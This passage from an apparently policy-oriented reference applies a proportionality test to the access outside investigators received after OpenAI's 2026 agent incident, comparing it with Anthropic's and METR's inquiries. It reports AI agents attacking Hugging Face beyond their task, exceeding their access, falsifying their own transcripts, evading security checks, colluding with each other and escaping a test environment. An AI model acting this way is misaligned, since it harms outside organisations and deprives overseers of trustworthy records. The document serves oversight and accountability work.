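The General Court rejected Meta's argument about leaks partly because it considered disclosure to outsiders hypothetical and saw no reason to assume that officials would break their duty of secrecy. A provider worried about its model weights would have a better argument, because hackers could steal them even if every official kept that duty. The provider should still support the argument with evidence, such as a weakness in the system where the Commission's experts plan to store the weights.

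These cases differ from external AI evaluation mainly in who requests access. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, and a litigant can ask a judge to enforce a demand. Both also work under rules that punish misuse of what they receive. A private evaluator normally has only the rights in its contract, so the Meta ruling doesn't let it force a provider to hand over activations, or let a provider force it to accept a data room.

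Private parties can still copy the procedures. Their contract could, for example, borrow the 15-day limit from Article 40 and name a neutral person to settle disagreements. That person would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a proposed alternative would work, and both sides would have to agree on who it is before any dispute arose.

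## The test applied to the investigation of OpenAI's 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They published their terms of access and a dated account of what they learned on each visit, so this is one of the few access decisions that others can check against the proportionality test.

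OpenAI granted the access by agreement, so no authority had to apply the test. OpenAI also didn't have to report the incident under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The four-step analysis below, including every grade, is this reference's own.

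### The terms of access

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answer seven questions that they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

1. Which models took part in the attack?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
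6. Did they collaborate with each other?
7. Did the benchmark they were working on contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be investigated. The agreement excluded all others, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

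| Term | What the investigators got | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, in three visits | It had planned two days, then invited them back twice |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the data was from 7 July or later | An agent first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July |
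| Main model | No use of it | It had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too |
| Data | About 1,300 full transcripts, 1.2 million message records and interviews with nine researchers | It supplied further data on request but gave no direct access to its systems |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms in general | It could redact any other non-public information, and mostly cited intellectual property when it did |

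The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They say that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

They praised OpenAI for sharing so much and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Goyal and colleagues were more critical, citing the six days, the seven questions, the missing model and the right to redact as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an outside investigator should have. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, left out the exact prompt it had given the agents.

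The access also fell short of what METR had called for on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or work in the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

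METR added that it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the resulting model behaved. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

These requests form three packages. OpenAI granted the first, transcripts and interviews. It granted the second, use of the models involved, only for the less important model. It didn't grant the third, training data and training history.

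### Two aims

Most of the seven questions are meant to establish what the agents did. METR's proposal also aims to find out why the models were disposed to act this way and whether they would do so again. Both aims are legitimate, and neither specifies a form of access in advance.

OpenAI was entitled to start with the first aim. METR accepts that a narrower initial investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The test therefore doesn't show that the seven questions were improper, and it can't make a company choose the wider aim.

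Question 7 covers only one possible cause. Many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, and the investigators found that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. They couldn't examine whether training had made the agents too willing to cheat or to help each other. Readers might therefore overestimate the benchmark's importance because it was the only cause within the investigation's scope.

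OpenAI hasn't named a decision that depended on the answers, so we have to assume the second aim was important. The company probably meant to train further models by similar methods, and if so, it needed to know whether those methods had caused the behaviour.

### What each package can reveal

#### Transcripts and interviews

This package was clearly suitable for finding out what happened. The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also read the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task.

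Some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which weakened the evidence. The investigators found such entries in about 7% of transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

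The date limit also made it harder to rule out tampering with the evidence. OpenAI collected the message records on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the system holding them to alter them fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the records, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check. An end date of 13 July makes sense for an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but the evidence about that attack remained exposed for another week. The investigators should have been able to check the later transcripts for tampering, even if they answered no questions about the later events.

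Transcripts are much less useful for the second aim. An agent's written reasoning may show why it thought the attack would help, but not how it became willing to attack anyone. An investigation with this scope therefore can't identify causes in training, and OpenAI can't cite it as evidence that training wasn't to blame.

#### Running the models

The best evidence for the second package comes from another company, Anthropic, which has published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Their written reasoning had repeatedly stated that they were in one.

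Anthropic then re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and varied the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the target was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and that Anthropic itself should have been more cautious about taking the model's statements as true.

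In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model, it usually continued the attack, so anyone reading only the original transcript might have been wrongly reassured.

Running a model can therefore show whether its behaviour was typical, which one transcript can't. Applying this argument to OpenAI assumes that the method would have worked equally well there. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a model working alone, whereas OpenAI's agents influenced each other, and a group of 1,200 would be much harder to recreate. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the re-run as a test.

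#### Training data and history

There were specific reasons to look at training in this case. In a passage Forlini quotes, OpenAI's report acknowledges that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they took orders from each other so readily. The investigators couldn't pursue this. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

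A search of the training data might still find little. Anthropic searched its own training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Such reasoning hadn't become more common during the training runs it examined, which counts against the idea that those runs reinforced it.

Like other requests for training data, this one passes the lenient Canadian version of suitability but might fail Mougan and colleagues' stricter one.

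### Milder versions of each package

#### A selection of transcripts

OpenAI's three invitations were in effect an unplanned experiment on how much investigators miss with a milder form of access. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and later about 200 more. After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. After the second, they suspected that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked and put the figure at roughly 30%.

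For the third visit, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message channel. The enlarged set covered slightly more than 90% of agents' activity on that channel in the main week. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified their transcripts.

The original selection was therefore not an equally informative alternative, even on a generous reading of necessity. The fuller set was also less burdensome to provide than OpenAI had expected. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader dataset, and OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial additional time. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI provided most of what they needed, though in a narrower form than they had first requested.

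Six days were probably too few even for the seven questions. The investigators ran twelve AI searches over the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to study much of the output from three of them. One of these covered how agents evaded security checks, which bears directly on question 5. A longer investigation would have taken more of OpenAI's staff time, but it wouldn't have exposed any new kind of secret.

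OpenAI has since hosted outsiders for longer. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. This work covered safeguards, which the July agreement had excluded.

#### A substitute for the main model

OpenAI said it withheld the main model because nobody could use it. This might be a good reason, but it doesn't offer a milder alternative, because it leaves the question about the model's behaviour unanswered. The explanation belongs in the balancing step, as evidence that OpenAI considered the model dangerous to run.

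The investigators had some real alternatives. They could have re-run GPT-5.6 Sol, which they were already using for their analysis. But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack and the main model for about 95%, and the two might differ in the respect that mattered. OpenAI's staff could also have run experiments that the investigators designed, which would have given fewer people access to the main model. But the staff would have needed access to it first, and the investigators would have found it harder to follow up an unexpected result.

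Giving investigators a copy of the weights to keep outside OpenAI would fail this step, because they could run the same experiments on an isolated computer at OpenAI's premises. METR's proposal requires only that investigators can run the models, so they wouldn't need their own copy.

All this assumes that OpenAI could have restored the model. It probably could have, because it said that it had encrypted the model and restricted access to it, not that it had deleted it.

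#### Counts instead of training data

METR already proposes fairly limited access to training data. A classifier can search the data on OpenAI's computers and count how often agents cheated or contacted each other at each stage of training. The investigators would see the counts and perhaps a few examples. They would need to read more of the data only if the counts were puzzling, so a request for all of it at the start would fail this step.

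We have to assume that OpenAI kept the relevant training records in a form that a classifier could search. This is plausible because Anthropic could search the records of its own training runs.

### Weighing the packages

The table uses Alexy's weight formula with equal abstract weights. Each gain or loss, scored from 1 (light) to 4 (serious), is multiplied by the reliability of the evidence for it. The first row compares the transcripts and interviews with no access, and each later row covers only what one form of access would add to them. The row on reading the training data covers what reading it would add to the counts.

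| Access | Gain | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and interviews | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4, passes |
| Running the main model, if isolation limits the harm | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 2, passes |
| Running the main model, if it could escape again | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1, tie |
| Classifier counts from the training data | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2, passes |
| Reading the training data as well | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.25, fails |
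| Retraining the main model without some of its data | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.5, fails |

The first row is the most certain because the benefit and the burden both occurred. The investigators learned a great deal. OpenAI spent staff time and computing credits and revealed some secrets to three people, but it then invited them back twice, so the burden can't have been very heavy.

The gain is serious in most of the other rows because a model disposed to attack outsiders might do so again. The exception is reading the training data, which would probably add little to the counts. In all of these rows, the evidence for a gain is no more than plausible because the best of it comes from Anthropic's experiments, not from OpenAI's models.

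The table doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have switched the main model back on, because that depends on whether the company could isolate it. The model had already got out of one test environment. OpenAI is in the best position to know, so it's fair to expect an explanation of why an isolated machine wasn't safe enough. In its public statement, OpenAI described what it did with the model but not whether it considered using an isolated machine. If the risk was serious, the result is a tie and OpenAI was entitled to refuse.

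The light grade for classifier counts depends on the assumption that the investigators wouldn't leak what they saw. METR puts training processes and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of information, and as far as METR knows, nobody accessed anything in that category during its two security incidents in 2026. A provider might still prefer a moderate grade because a count of cheating at each stage reveals something about how it trains its models, and the result would then be a tie.

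Retraining fails the test because its cost is certain and could be enormous for a frontier model. Experiments on a much smaller model would cost less, and the grade would change if researchers showed that the results carried over to the larger one.

### The right to redact

OpenAI's right to redact has to be assessed separately, because it limited what the public learned rather than what the investigators saw. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, and redaction serves it.

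Necessity is harder to show. The right covered any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms, so as written it also covered findings that were merely embarrassing. A narrower right, limited to technical details and security risks, would have protected OpenAI's secrets equally well. Under the test, the clause was therefore broader than necessary.

OpenAI often accepted a milder restriction than deleting material. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to the company. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of these, and they paraphrased others. Readers lost some detail but could still follow the argument.

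Similar clauses have had very different results elsewhere. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely, but made no redactions. The reviewers had seen only the company's risk report, so there may have been little to redact.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic would show it to evaluators and have them share their evidence and conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted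 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Deeper access may therefore leave the public with less evidence to check, because more of what evaluators see is secret.

In both of those cases, as at OpenAI, the evaluators could at least tell readers whether the company had used its right to redact. But readers can't use the test to decide whether a particular redaction was justified, because only the evaluator and the company know what was removed. A neutral person who read both versions could decide, but neither company's published terms provide for one.

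Investigators may also face pressure that no redaction would reveal. If they can come back only when the company invites them, they have a reason to be gentle. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The four steps don't capture this drawback of access by agreement.

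### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR later agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents on broader terms. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that its employees could share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic didn't specify in its summary of the agreement whether METR could run the models or search the training data.

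The wider range of transcripts was useful before METR had reported. Anthropic's original scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is good evidence for letting investigators look outside the dates a company first chooses, which OpenAI's agreement mostly prevented.

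If the eight weeks began with the announcement on 9 September, they ended in early November unless the parties extended them. METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents as of 23 November, but the list omits some of METR's reports, so METR may have published one by then.
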